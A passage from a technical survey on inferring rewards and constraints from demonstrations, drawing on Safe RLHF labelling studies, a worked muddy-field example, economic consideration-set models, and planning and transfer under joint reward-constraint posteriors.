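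This constraint is soft because it applies only to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of +20 would still satisfy it, since their average is below zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy even this average constraint.

To test the value of separate labels for helpfulness and safety, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give one overall preference instead. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. Training on the overall preference improved helpfulness, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. The higher agreement is only modest evidence that the labels measure different things, because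 crowdworkers could also agree by ranking the more pleasant answer higher on both.

### Whether the two labels are correlated

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a correlation coefficient between Safe RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The labels might be correlated because safer answers really are less helpful, which is not a problem as long as there are exceptions. They might also be correlated because a person's opinion of one quality influences their rating of the other, which makes the two harder to separate.

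Suppose the porter rates routes for unpleasantness and for rule-breaking, and each rating has an error of 0.1. Without leakage, the analyst can measure $a-b$ with a standard error of 0.14. If the ratings actually measure $a+0.8b$ and $b+0.8a$, their difference is only $0.2(a-b)$. The analyst has to divide it by 0.2 to recover $a-b$, which raises the standard error to 0.71. An analyst who doesn't know about the leakage won't make this correction and will estimate $a-b$ at a fifth of its true size.

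Recent work suggests that the relationship between helpfulness and harmlessness depends strongly on which answers people judge. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) ranks answers separately for each quality. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that many of the harmlessness pairs it drew from this dataset set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer. Since refusals are usually unhelpful, such pairs make the two qualities look opposed. But in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained models to give as much help as they safely could, and human reviewers rated them both safer and more helpful. A version of GPT-5 trained this way gave half as many clearly unsafe answers as the earlier o3, and reviewers more often judged its answers more helpful.

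*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' overall preferences with their own safety ratings. In 19.8% of votes, the preferred answer was no better on any safety criterion. When the answers were split into two groups by length, the correlation between preference and harmlessness was 0.25 in one group and −0.14 in the other. An overall preference therefore can't replace a safety label, and a correlation measured on one kind of answer may not hold for another.

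A safety ranking can't replace a safe-or-unsafe label either, because the safer of two answers may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check the answers that PKU-SafeRLHF marks as safer, and the model classified 82.2% of them as unsafe.

Even good separate labels can interfere with each other if a single model learns from both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The mixed models got right, on average, only 57% of the judgements on helpfulness tasks and 62% of those on harmlessness tasks that at least one specialised model got right. Nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness or harmlessness were associated with both. These results support Dai and colleagues' decision to train two models.

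The cost model may need more data than the reward model. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to prompts with images and added labels for minor, moderate and severe harm. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely better than chance. With 15,000 comparisons, the cost model reached 79.3%.

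### Stops and corrections

A stop is evidence that something was wrong, but it may not show what. Suppose the walker is riding in a self-steering cart and presses the stop button when the cart turns into the muddy field. The chance that a walker would press it is 90% if the field is closed, or if it is open and $w=6$. If the field is open, the chance is 50% for $w=2$ and 5% for $w=0$. After the stop, the probability of a closed field is still 0.76, because an open field with $w=6$, which was already the main alternative, predicts the stop just as well.

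Where the walker stops the cart can be much better evidence. Suppose a strip just inside the gate is dry, 90% of walkers who stop because of the rule stop at the gate, and 90% of those who stop because of the mud wait until the first puddle. A stop at the gate then raises the probability of a closed field to 0.97, while a stop at the puddle lowers it to 0.26.

A correction also shows what the person wants instead. If the walker steers the cart onto a dry boardwalk across the same field, the problem was the mud. If the walker steers it around the fence, the problem could be either the mud or the field itself. Corrections therefore distinguish these explanations best when the walker can avoid the mud without leaving the field.

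### Direct questions

The analyst can ask, "Is it forbidden to cross this field?" If the answer is right 95% of the time whether the field is open or closed, a "yes" raises the probability that the field is closed from 0.76 to 0.98, and a "no" lowers it to 0.14.

If people misunderstand the question, their answers may reflect their tastes. If walkers who hate mud say "yes" half the time even when the field is open, because they take the question to be whether one should cross it, a "yes" raises the probability that the field is closed only to 0.86. A farmer who wants to keep people out would say "yes" in either case, so that answer is no evidence. A "yes" from a second, independent person with 95% reliability would raise the probability from 0.98 to 0.999, but asking the same person again may add nothing.

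Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without having a settled opinion, or interpret the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. These were judgements about values, and people may answer more reliably about a rule posted on a gate. An analyst can estimate how reliable the answers are by including questions about fields whose status is known.

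### Choosing a question about the muddy field

Before asking anything, an analyst can calculate how much each possible query would be expected to reveal. We measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. After five detours, the probability of a closed field is 0.76, which leaves 0.79 bits of uncertainty about whether it is closed ($c$). The expected information from a query with answer $y$ is

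$$I(c;y) = H(c) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(c \mid y),$$

where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty now and $H(c \mid y)$ is the uncertainty after a particular answer. With the 95% reliable question, a "yes" has a probability of 0.73 and leaves 0.12 bits, and a "no" has a probability of 0.27 and leaves 0.59. The expected remainder is 0.25 bits, so the question provides 0.55.

The table also shows the information about the whole pair of dislike and rule, which starts with 2.05 bits of uncertainty.

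| Query | Bits about the rule | Bits about the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary demonstration | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| "Which route would you take if both were allowed?" | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Learning the dislike $w$ exactly | 0.26 | 1.51 |
| "Is it forbidden?", 95% reliable | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A demonstration with the bridge down | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Learning the exact strength of the walker's dislike gives less than half as much information about the rule as one fallible answer about the field. If the dislike turns out to be 0 or 2, the field is almost certainly closed. But there is a 49% chance that it is 6, which would explain the detours almost as well as a closed field does. Uncertainty about the rule would then rise from 0.79 bits to 1.00.

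The demonstration with the bridge down is the most informative only because the largest dislike on the list is 6. If we add a dislike of 15, with equal priors on all four values, this demonstration provides 0.32 bits about the rule and the direct question provides 0.64. The question also takes a minute, while the analyst may wait months for the bridge to fail.

The best query also depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst who needs to know whether a delivery robot may cross the field should ask about the rule, but one who wants to reduce the total uncertainty about the rule and the dislike together should ask about the dislike first.

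### Published methods for choosing queries

Researchers have automated this choice for constraints and for rewards separately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* draws several plausible constraints from its posterior. For each one, the method finds the point on the boundary where the method is most uncertain. It then asks for a demonstration with a start and goal chosen so that the shortest path should press against the boundary there.

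In simulations, this method classified more points correctly as safe or unsafe than one that chose starts and goals at random. For a vehicle steering around three differently shaped obstacles, it got between 0% and 0.4% of points wrong, compared with 0.9% to 5.1% for random choices. For a quadcopter, it got 0.8% wrong, compared with 5.8% for random choices. The simulated demonstrators minimized a known cost based on distance, so the queries did not have to reduce uncertainty about the reward.

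Other methods address uncertainty about the reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the learner ask for help in states where its learned policy risks a large loss. In tests on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, choosing a query took about 0.01 seconds when people critiqued the robot's behaviour, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) has the learner request demonstrations in the states expected to be most informative about how much reward its actions would lose. It also offers a version for cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself.

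*Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* lists active learning as one use of a posterior over constraints, and Papadimitriou and Brown suggest using margins to choose queries in future work. No published method appears to choose queries by their effect on the joint uncertainty about reward and constraint.

An analyst with samples from the joint posterior could estimate how much a question would reveal about the reward and constraint by calculating the probability of each answer under every sampled pair. The expected information is the uncertainty of the averaged answer probabilities minus the average uncertainty of the answer within each pair. Fixing the reward instead can make a useful question look unnecessary. For example, an analyst who assumes that the walker does not mind mud has only 0.0004 bits of uncertainty left after five detours about whether the field is closed,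 and would see no reason to ask.

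## How economists separate restricted options from tastes

A shop's sales records are ambiguous in the same way as the muddy field example. A household that never buys a certain coffee may dislike it, may use a shop that doesn't stock it, or may never have noticed it on the shelf. Economists and marketing researchers call the options a person chooses among the choice set, or the consideration set when attention limits it. They have tried to separate these sets from tastes since the 1970s, usually with records from many people.

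### Choosing in two stages

Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, treated a choice as two steps. A person first gets a set of options $G$ and then picks one of them. The probability of choosing option $j$ is a sum over all the sets that contain it:

$$P(j \mid w, \gamma) = \sum_{G \ni j} P(G \mid \gamma)\, P(j \mid G, w).$$

The second factor depends on tastes $w$, and for a noisily rational demonstrator it is the likelihood used throughout the muddy example. The first factor serves as the prior on constraints, since $G$ is everything outside the forbidden set $C$. Economists with data on thousands of shoppers can estimate the first factor's parameters $\gamma$, but an analyst with one demonstrator has to supply them.

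According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Manski also proposed a model in which option sets form independently of preferences. The muddy example made the same assumption, because the field had an even chance of being closed whatever the dislike.

The probability of a series of choices also depends on whether the set of available options changes between them. Suppose the walker does not mind mud and the field has an even chance of being closed. The probability of five detours in a row is 0.50 if the farmer decides once whether to close the field, and 0.05 if the farmer decides afresh each morning. A shopper's attention may change from week to week, but a rule usually stays in force, so the sum over sets has to cover the whole record rather than each choice separately.

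### What happens when analysts ignore the restrictions

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five products. Everyone gave the products' one measured feature a weight of 2. When the analyst assumed everyone had all five products, the estimated weight fell to 1.28 if half the people were missing one random product, and to 0.86 if 30% of people had only two products.

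Letting tastes vary between people did not solve the problem. When one product was unavailable to 10% of people, this more flexible model got the average weight almost right. But it estimated a standard deviation of about 0.5 across people whose tastes were identical, because differences in their available options showed up as differences in taste.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo and models of consideration set and parameter heterogeneity* (Chiang, Chib and Narasimhan, 1999) samples taste parameters together with consideration sets, the brands each household considers, from supermarket scanner records of household purchases. It finds that ignoring differences in consideration sets understates the effect of marketing, such as prices and promotions, and overstates the effects of brand preference and past purchases. A household that never considers a brand will not respond when the brand's price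 falls, and a model that assumes the household considered the brand has to attribute the lack of response to loyalty or indifference to price.

Their sampler is close to what a joint posterior over rewards and constraints requires, but it sums over every possible set. Van Nierop, Paap and colleagues say in *Retrieving Unobserved Consideration Sets from Household Panel Data* (2005) that this quickly becomes infeasible beyond four brands. The number of non-empty sets grows from 15 with four brands to 255 with eight. Their model has one equation for whether each brand enters the set, with correlations between brands, and another for the choice within the set. Chib and Shimizu (2023) later scaled joint sampling to weekly purchases of 101 cereal brands.

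A good fit to purchases does not prove that the inferred sets are real. van Nierop and colleagues quote a warning by Roberts and Lattin that such a set might be "just a statistical artifact of the data". To check, they had people choose among eight laundry detergents on a simulated supermarket shelf on ten occasions, then asked which brands they had considered. They concluded that choices alone reliably reveal the sets. This supports the general method, but prices, promotions and shelf positions changed between occasions in their experiment, and recordings of one routine task lack that variation.

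Van Nierop, Bronnenberg and colleagues changed their conclusion about whether restrictions come in groups. In 2005 they reported that, after accounting for observed effects, whether a household considered one brand had little correlation with whether it considered another. In the published version (2010), they found that consideration does vary together across brands, mainly because of unobserved differences between consumers.

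### Price changes that should have equal effects

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use a pattern in demand that cannot occur in standard models if everyone considers everything. Suppose there are two insurance plans, and customers stay with plan 0 unless they stop to compare. They compare with probability $\mu(p_0)$, which may rise when their own plan's price $p_0$ rises. The share choosing plan 1 is then

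$$s_1 = \mu(p_0)\, s_1^*(p_0 - p_1),$$

where $s_1^*$ is the share among customers who compare. It depends only on the price difference, so if everyone compared, raising the price of plan 0 by one unit would have the same effect as lowering the price of plan 1 by one unit.

Now suppose that 20% of customers compare, and that at equal prices half of those choose plan 1, which gives it 10% of the market. A price advantage of one unit raises the half to 73%. If plan 1 becomes one unit cheaper, its market share rises to 14.6%. If plan 0 becomes one unit dearer instead, and this prompts 30% of customers to compare, the share rises to 21.9%. The price difference is the same in both cases, so the ratio of the two shares, 1.5, must be the increase in comparing. For small price changes, the same argument gives

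$$\frac{d \log \mu}{d p_0} = \frac{1}{s_1}\left[\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_1}\right].$$

This determines the proportional change in attention but not its level, since a rise from 40% to 60% would give the same ratio. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone compares plans once the default is expensive enough, or that attention follows a logistic curve. They also assume that a dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on, and that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to those on taste.

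The researchers tested a version with many products on 149 students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods at random prices. They controlled which goods appeared and made expensive ones appear more often. The table shows the estimated effects of one extra dollar, on the scale of the exponential choice rule.

| Information used | Effect on liking | Effect on appearing |
|---|---|---|
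| Choices and the actual subsets | −0.173 | 0.150 (set by the researchers) |
| Choices, assuming all ten goods were available | −0.054 | – |
| Choices, with unknown subsets, by maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 |
| Choices, with unknown subsets, by matching the asymmetries | −0.157 | 0.133 |

The estimates are good even when the subsets are unknown, but the standard errors for the effect on liking are about seven times as large as when the subsets are known. Matching that precision would take roughly 50 times as many choices. The test was favourable to the model because the researchers generated the subsets by the same kind of rule that the model assumed.

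Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied 79,286 people with prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. About 94% kept the previous year's plan. If everyone had considered every plan, this would imply that people disliked switching as much as losing $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimate to $287 and implied that only 15% of people considered any alternative in a given year. Nobody knows the true figures here, but switching responded almost three times as strongly to the premium of a person's own plan as to rival premiums.

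The method detects only constraints that change when prices change, so it misses permanent prohibitions. Suppose 40% of walkers always face a closed field and the rest choose freely. Making the detour one unit worse then raises crossings by exactly as much as making the field one unit better, so there is no asymmetry to detect. The prohibition shows up only as a ceiling of 60% on crossings, even when the detour is very bad, as on the morning when the bridge was down.

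### Bounds without a model of the restrictions

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, avoid assuming how option sets arise. They assume only that everyone has at least $\kappa$ of the $n$ options, and they let the sets depend on tastes in any way. Someone with at least $\kappa$ options always gets one of their $n-\kappa+1$ favourites, because at most $n-\kappa$ options are missing. For any group of options $K$, therefore,

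$$P(\text{choice in } K) \le P(\text{at least one of the } n-\kappa+1 \text{ favourites is in } K).$$

If three roads lead to a town and at least two are always open, every driver takes their first or second choice. So if 30% take the coast road, at least 30% rank it first or second.

The muddy field has only two routes and one may be closed, so $\kappa$ is 1 and the inequality gives no information. A limit on how often the field is closed would help. Suppose every walker, whatever their taste, has at most a 30% chance of finding the field closed, the detour is always open, and 65% of walkers take it. If a share $q$ prefer the detour, at most $q + 0.3(1-q)$ will take it, so $q$ is at least 50%. It is also at most 65%, because everyone who prefers the detour can take it. These bounds ignore noise in the walkers' choices.

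Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 households choosing a car insurance deductible, the part of each claim the customer pays. They assumed that each household had considered at least three of the five available deductibles. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $100, and they measured risk aversion by how much more than $100 a household would pay to avoid that risk. The 95% confidence interval for average risk aversion ran from $62 to $307.

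Two models that specified how the sets arose gave much narrower intervals. One assumed that all sets of a given size were equally likely and produced $115 to $117. The other gave each deductible its own chance of entering the set and produced $211 to $216. The intervals do not overlap, so at least one is wrong, and the data reject the first model. An analyst who reports a joint posterior under a single convenient prior on constraints could also get a narrow but wrong interval.

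The data also contain evidence of restricted options that hardly depends on risk aversion. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 reduced the premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250, though the second step adds only half as much to what a household pays on a claim. A household that gains from the first step should therefore take the second as well. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. They may not have considered the better neighbouring option, although a household that simply picked a familiar figure would make the same choice. Under the model, the choices of at least 76% of households can be explained only by a restricted set of options.

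A demonstration can provide similar evidence. If a walker takes a route that is longer, steeper and muddier than an unused one, no reward weights that penalize distance, slope and mud can explain the choice. The analyst then has good reason to suspect that the unused route was prohibited or that the model is missing a feature.

Noise weakens the bounds considerably. Barseghyan and colleagues added random variation to the value of each deductible, with a standard deviation equal to half the average price difference between neighbouring options. The data were then practically compatible with every household being indifferent to risk.

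### Comparing only the options people have used

Crawford and colleagues call methods based on Manski's sum "integrating over" the unknown sets. These methods can recover both tastes and restrictions, but they need a model of how restrictions arise. The survey contrasts them with "differencing out", which estimates tastes from options that must have been available because the person chose them at some point.

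The earlier comparison of the porter's corridor and courtyard trips worked the same way, because under the exponential rule the odds between two available options do not depend on what else is available. Such an estimate needs no prior on closures or shortages, but it also provides no information about them. The method also drops people who always make the same choice, so it would discard the walker with five detours.

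Guevara's *A Note on "A Survey of Preference Estimation"* pointed out an error in the original version of the method, which Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) fixed in a correction to their survey. Suppose shoppers choose A over B 90% of the time and each makes two purchases. Only the 18% who buy one of each provide any information, because the others appear to have had only one option. Each of these 18% bought one A and one B, so the original formula implies that they like both equally. The corrected formula compares only the orders "A then B" and "B then A", so it can measure responses to changing prices but not a constant preference for A.

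The error matters less with longer records. In simulations with ten choices per person, both versions estimated the true weight to within about 1.3% on average.

The survey's application to chocolate bars shows that ignoring restrictions can also make people look more sensitive to price. In the corrected results, the average price coefficient was −1.74 when the model included all the bars as options, but −0.78 when it included only bars people had bought before. The direction of the error depends on which options people miss. In the students' experiment, expensive goods appeared more often, which made people seem willing to pay more. If people overlook expensive goods, they seem more averse to high prices than they are.

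### Applying this to demonstrations

A demonstration with raised stakes, like the one with the bridge down, corresponds to a price change. The insurance example also shows how to check whether permission changes with the stakes. Travel time can replace price if a minute matters equally on every route. An analyst could lengthen the detour by ten minutes on some days and shorten the field path by ten minutes on others. If walkers cross the field more often on the days with the longer detour, permission or attention probably does change. A fixed rule would produce equal crossing rates, but so would the absence of a rule.

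This comparison needs more data than most demonstration studies collect. In the insurance example, separating the two market shares by two standard errors takes about 220 independent choices under each condition. Park and colleagues trained their robot on one demonstration, and Shah and colleagues used 20 in their main experiment.

The two-stage formula is also hard to apply directly to long trajectories. Five actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion possible action sequences, too many to estimate the probability that each one is available. These probabilities are not independent either, because closing one tile removes every route that crosses it. The formula is therefore more practical when the unknown set consists of tiles or rules and the planner works out which trajectories remain.

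Economists can often treat an unavailable product and an unnoticed one alike, since both are missing from the set the buyer chooses from. The difference matters to someone who will act on the result, because a robot may use a path that the walker never noticed, but not one that the farmer has closed. Suppose the prior probability is 0.4 that the field is closed, 0.1 that it is open but the walker doesn't know about the path, and 0.5 that it is open and the walker knows. After five detours, these become 0.61, 0.15 and 0.24. More detours cannot change the ratio between the first two, because the walker would detour every time in either case. Showing the walker a map would help tell these two cases apart. If the walker then crosses the next morning, the field was open all along, and the probability that the walker had not known about the path is about 0.90.

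## Planning and transferring under the joint posterior

After watching the walker make five detours, a robot has to choose its own route while the field is still only 76% likely to be closed. It can use the joint posterior to weigh the possibilities, but separate summaries of the reward and the constraint can mislead it.

Suppose a cart carries the walker on a morning when the detour has a penalty of 5 instead of 3. Crossing is allowed and better for the walker only if the field is open and the walker's dislike of mud is below 4. Multiplying the marginal probabilities of these two conditions gives 0.12, but the joint posterior gives 0.008, because a walker with a dislike that mild would probably have crossed an open field on at least one of the five mornings.

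Separate summaries can also make a forbidden route look acceptable. In the earlier case, either a closed field or a closed lane would explain the detours, and each rule has a probability of 0.53. Treating the two rules as independent gives a 22% chance that neither exists and the shortcut is allowed, but the correct figure is about 0.01%.

The same problem arises with the porter's two ward penalties, $a$ for dislike and $b$ for the rule, where drawing them independently raises the standard deviation of their total from 0.1 to 1.0. If the total is about 3 and a ward trip now saves four minutes, worth 1 each, the trip is worthwhile under practically every joint draw but not under about 16% of the independent draws. A planner that accepts a 5% risk of a bad choice would therefore wrongly reject the trip if it used independent draws.

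### Evaluating plans on joint draws

A planner can use the output of a joint sampler in four steps:

1. Draw pairs $(w_i, C_i)$ from the joint posterior, and never combine the reward from one pair with the constraint from another.
2. For each candidate plan and each pair, calculate the plan's return and check whether it breaks $C_i$. Use $w_i$ for the return if the plan serves the demonstrator, and the new user's reward if it serves someone else.
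3. Discard every plan that breaks the constraint in more than a chosen share $\alpha$ of the $N$ draws:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the plan breaks } C_i\bigr] \le \alpha.$$

4. Choose the remaining plan with the highest average return, and check it again on fresh draws.

A planner that samples reward-constraint pairs from the posterior has to keep each pair fixed for the whole plan. Suppose a plan crosses a field on 100 days, and there is a 5% chance that the field is closed the whole time. If the planner draws a new pair for every crossing, it will estimate a 99% chance of at least one violation. The correct chance is 5%, but if the field is closed, all 100 crossings are violations.

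Step 4 uses fresh draws to guard against plans that pass by luck. About three in ten plans with a true violation risk of 7% would pass a 5% limit on 100 independent draws. Even a plan with no violations in 100 draws could have a true risk of 3%.

A limit on the probability of violation doesn't account for how severe the violation is. With a soft constraint, two plans might each exceed the cost limit in 5% of draws, one by 1 and the other by 100. The planner can tell them apart by averaging the worst 5% of outcomes for each plan, a measure called conditional value at risk.

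*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) applies this measure to draws of a hidden parameter. In an insertion task, controllers that limited the average of the worst 10% or less of safety outcomes succeeded. A controller that used the worst 50% did not complete the insertion, and neither did one that planned at the posterior mean. The posterior-mean controller also lacked a term for unusually high costs, which may also have contributed to its failure.

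The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that limits on the probability of violation require credible probabilities. On a ridge, those probabilities come largely from the prior. After five detours, for example, crossing the muddy field would satisfy a 5% limit only if the analyst's prior probability that the field was closed had been below about 1 in 60.

### What a new learner inherits

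Mud is not a problem for a robot on tracks, so the robot should inherit any prohibition on crossing but not the walker's dislike of mud. Crossing would save it 2 on an ordinary morning but has a 0.76 chance of violating a prohibition. The walker's dislike is still relevant, but only because it could also explain the detours.

A learner that assumes there are no prohibitions has to attribute the detours to dislike of the mud, and it estimates $w$ at about 6. If the robot uses this reward, crossing has a penalty of 7, so the robot will cross whenever the detour's penalty is more than about 7. When the bridge is down, the detour's penalty is 13, and the robot drives into a field that is probably closed. On ordinary mornings, if the field is open, the robot makes the opposite mistake and takes the detour to avoid mud that does not affect it.

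Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using a known reward: adding a correction to it until the expert's behaviour becomes optimal, and inferring a separate cost function. Their upper bound on the number of samples is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large for the separate cost function, or 100 times at a discount factor of 0.9. But they prove that a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel the correction, as the broken bridge does here. An inferred cost function still preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share.

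### Which uncertainty matters for which use

The next table shows how uncertain the relevant penalty is for several uses of the porter's record.

| Use | Relevant quantity | SD from joint draws | SD from separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the porter in the same hospital | $a+b$ | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Serve a different porter under the same rule | $b$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Serve the same porter after the rule is lifted | $a$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
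| Serve the same porter after the rule's penalty doubles | $a+2b$ | 0.72 | 1.59 |
| Choose between a disliked route and a restricted one | $a-b$ | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Copying the porter requires only the total, so the ridge does no harm. For a different porter, the marginal posterior of the rule is enough if the new porter's tastes are known or unrelated to the old one's. In the last row, one route has only the penalty $a$ and the other only $b$. If both penalties have the same mean, the disliked route has an 8% chance under the joint posterior of being worse by more than 2. A planner that draws $a$ and $b$ separately would get 2% and wrongly conclude that the risk was below a 5% limit.

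### When the surroundings change

New surroundings require more precise knowledge of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a noisy demonstrator, known constraint costs and a class of candidate rewards that includes the true one, $r^E$. They say that inference generalizes to a new setting if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same best policy there. Their Theorem 4.12 concerns all limits on the constraint costs and all transition probabilities close to the original ones. However small the range of transition probabilities, inference generalizes to all these settings if and only if every fitting reward $r$ satisfies

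$$r(s,a) = r^E(s,a) + k$$

for some constant $k$ that is the same for every state and action.

A constant is harmless because it changes every policy's score equally. Potential shaping is harmless only under the original transition probabilities $P$. If they change to $P'$, the shaping adjustment becomes

$$\eta-\gamma P\eta = (\eta-\gamma P'\eta) + \gamma(P'-P)\eta.$$

The term in the first brackets is harmless under $P'$, but the last term acts like a real reward. For example, suppose $\eta$ is 10 in one room and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If a repaired door makes an action 10 percentage points more likely to reach that room, the action will seem 0.9 better than it is.

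When there is more than one state, a reward with a free value for every state-action pair therefore never generalizes in this sense. The theorem is demanding because it covers every small change in the dynamics and every limit. An analyst interested in one new setting can check whether the sampled reward-constraint pairs lead to different plans there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested what happens when the limits change. On a 36-state grid, two cells had a reward of 0.5, and the agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular regions. Moves succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise ended in a random neighbouring cell. The learner received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error.

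One version of the learner knew the limits and another ignored them. Each used either 20 reward features, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, or 36, one for every cell. The rank test succeeds only for the 20 features. The table shows how far each learned policy's score, including the entropy bonus, fell short of the best possible.

| Inference | Reward features | Shortfall with the original limits | Shortfall with the limits lifted |
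|---|---|---|---|
| Limits known | 20 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Limits known | 36 | below 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Limits ignored | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

When the learner ignored the limits, the 36-feature reward did ten times better than the 20-feature one under the original limits, but only half as well once they were lifted. The 36-feature reward had a feature for every cell, so it could represent the limits as penalties on the restricted cells, and those penalties remained after the limits were lifted.

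When the learner knew the constraints, failing the rank test did very little harm. But the experiment changed only the constraints, so potential shaping could not cause errors. A joint learner would also have to infer the constraints.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that rewards learned from demonstrations in two unconstrained environments transfer better when the second principal angle between the environments is larger. The first angle is always zero because neither environment's demonstrations can identify a constant added to the reward.

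Constraints may also need adjusting when the dynamics change. For example, the car and the lorry need different stopping distances. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that forbidding collisions leads to the same best policies as forbidding every state from which a collision is unavoidable, so a learner cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two constraints applies. A planner for another vehicle should infer where the wall is and recalculate the stopping distance.

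### The price of treating every avoidance as forbidden

A simpler approach is to forbid everything the demonstrator avoided. This requires no inference about rewards and keeps the robot out of places where a mistake might be irreversible. Lindner and colleagues measure the loss from this caution as regret, the difference in reward between the best policy under the true constraints and the best policy under the learner's constraints.

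For the robot on tracks, the regret per ordinary trip is 2 if the field is open and zero if it is closed, so the expected regret is 0.48 per trip, or 96 over 200 trips. With the bridge down, the expected regret of a single trip is 2.9.

A planner could instead weigh the average gain against the average harm. If a violation does harm $H$, crossing is worthwhile when $H$ is below 2.6 on ordinary mornings and below 15.8 when the bridge is down. This turns the prohibition back into a penalty that can be outweighed, so the robot will cross whenever the detour is inconvenient enough. A limit on the probability of violation does not loosen as the detour becomes more inconvenient.

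Asking questions can often reduce what the robot loses by being cautious. One "no" to the earlier question of whether the field is forbidden still leaves a 14% chance of a violation, which is above the 5% limit. A second "no" from an independent, equally reliable person lowers the chance to 0.9%, so the robot can save 2 on every later trip.

Caution hurts performance most in places that nobody had a reason to visit. If every unvisited tile has a 10% chance of being forbidden, a 5% limit on that risk keeps the robot off all of them and confines it to recorded paths. Caution is better justified where demonstrators gave up a clear gain by staying away and a violation could not be undone. Elsewhere, their absence is hardly evidence of a constraint, and the robot should rely on what it knows about similar places, or ask.

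### Working with a partner whose limits are unknown

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to plan over joint samples of an unknown reward and an unknown constraint. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) plans over samples of an unknown constraint alone. A helper robot watches two others carry an object together, one of which has an unknown physical limit, such as a slow joint. The helper then replaces that robot's partner, and the new pair must carry an object past obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations.

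The helper scores every candidate limit by how well it predicts both robots' actions. The healthy robot's actions are useful evidence because that robot compensates for its partner. With two fixed arms and eight demonstrations, using both robots' actions reduced the error in the inferred limits from 0.043 to 0.019, where 0 is perfect. The next table shows successes out of 27 trials with obstacles, covering three limits in each setting.

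| Setting | Candidate limits | No demonstrations used | Inferred limits | True limits given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod carried in a plane | 2,665 | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Two fixed robot arms | 172 | 0 | 23 | 24 |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 475 | 7 | 17 | 19 |

The helper did almost as well when it inferred the limits as when it knew them. In the first two settings it planned over several candidate limits, while in the third it used only the most probable one. Ye and colleagues did not compare the two approaches in the same setting, so the results do not show how much planning over several candidates helped.

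The study assumes that the helper knows the partner's goal and that both robots pursue the same task score, apart from some noise, so the partner has no preferences of its own. A partner that could raise its arm but avoided it to spare a worn joint might produce the same recorded behavior as one that could not raise it, and the other robot would compensate in the same way. The helper would then rule out a movement that the partner could still make, even if it were the only way past an obstacle. To allow for this, each hypothesis would have to include both a physical limit and a possible reluctance to move.
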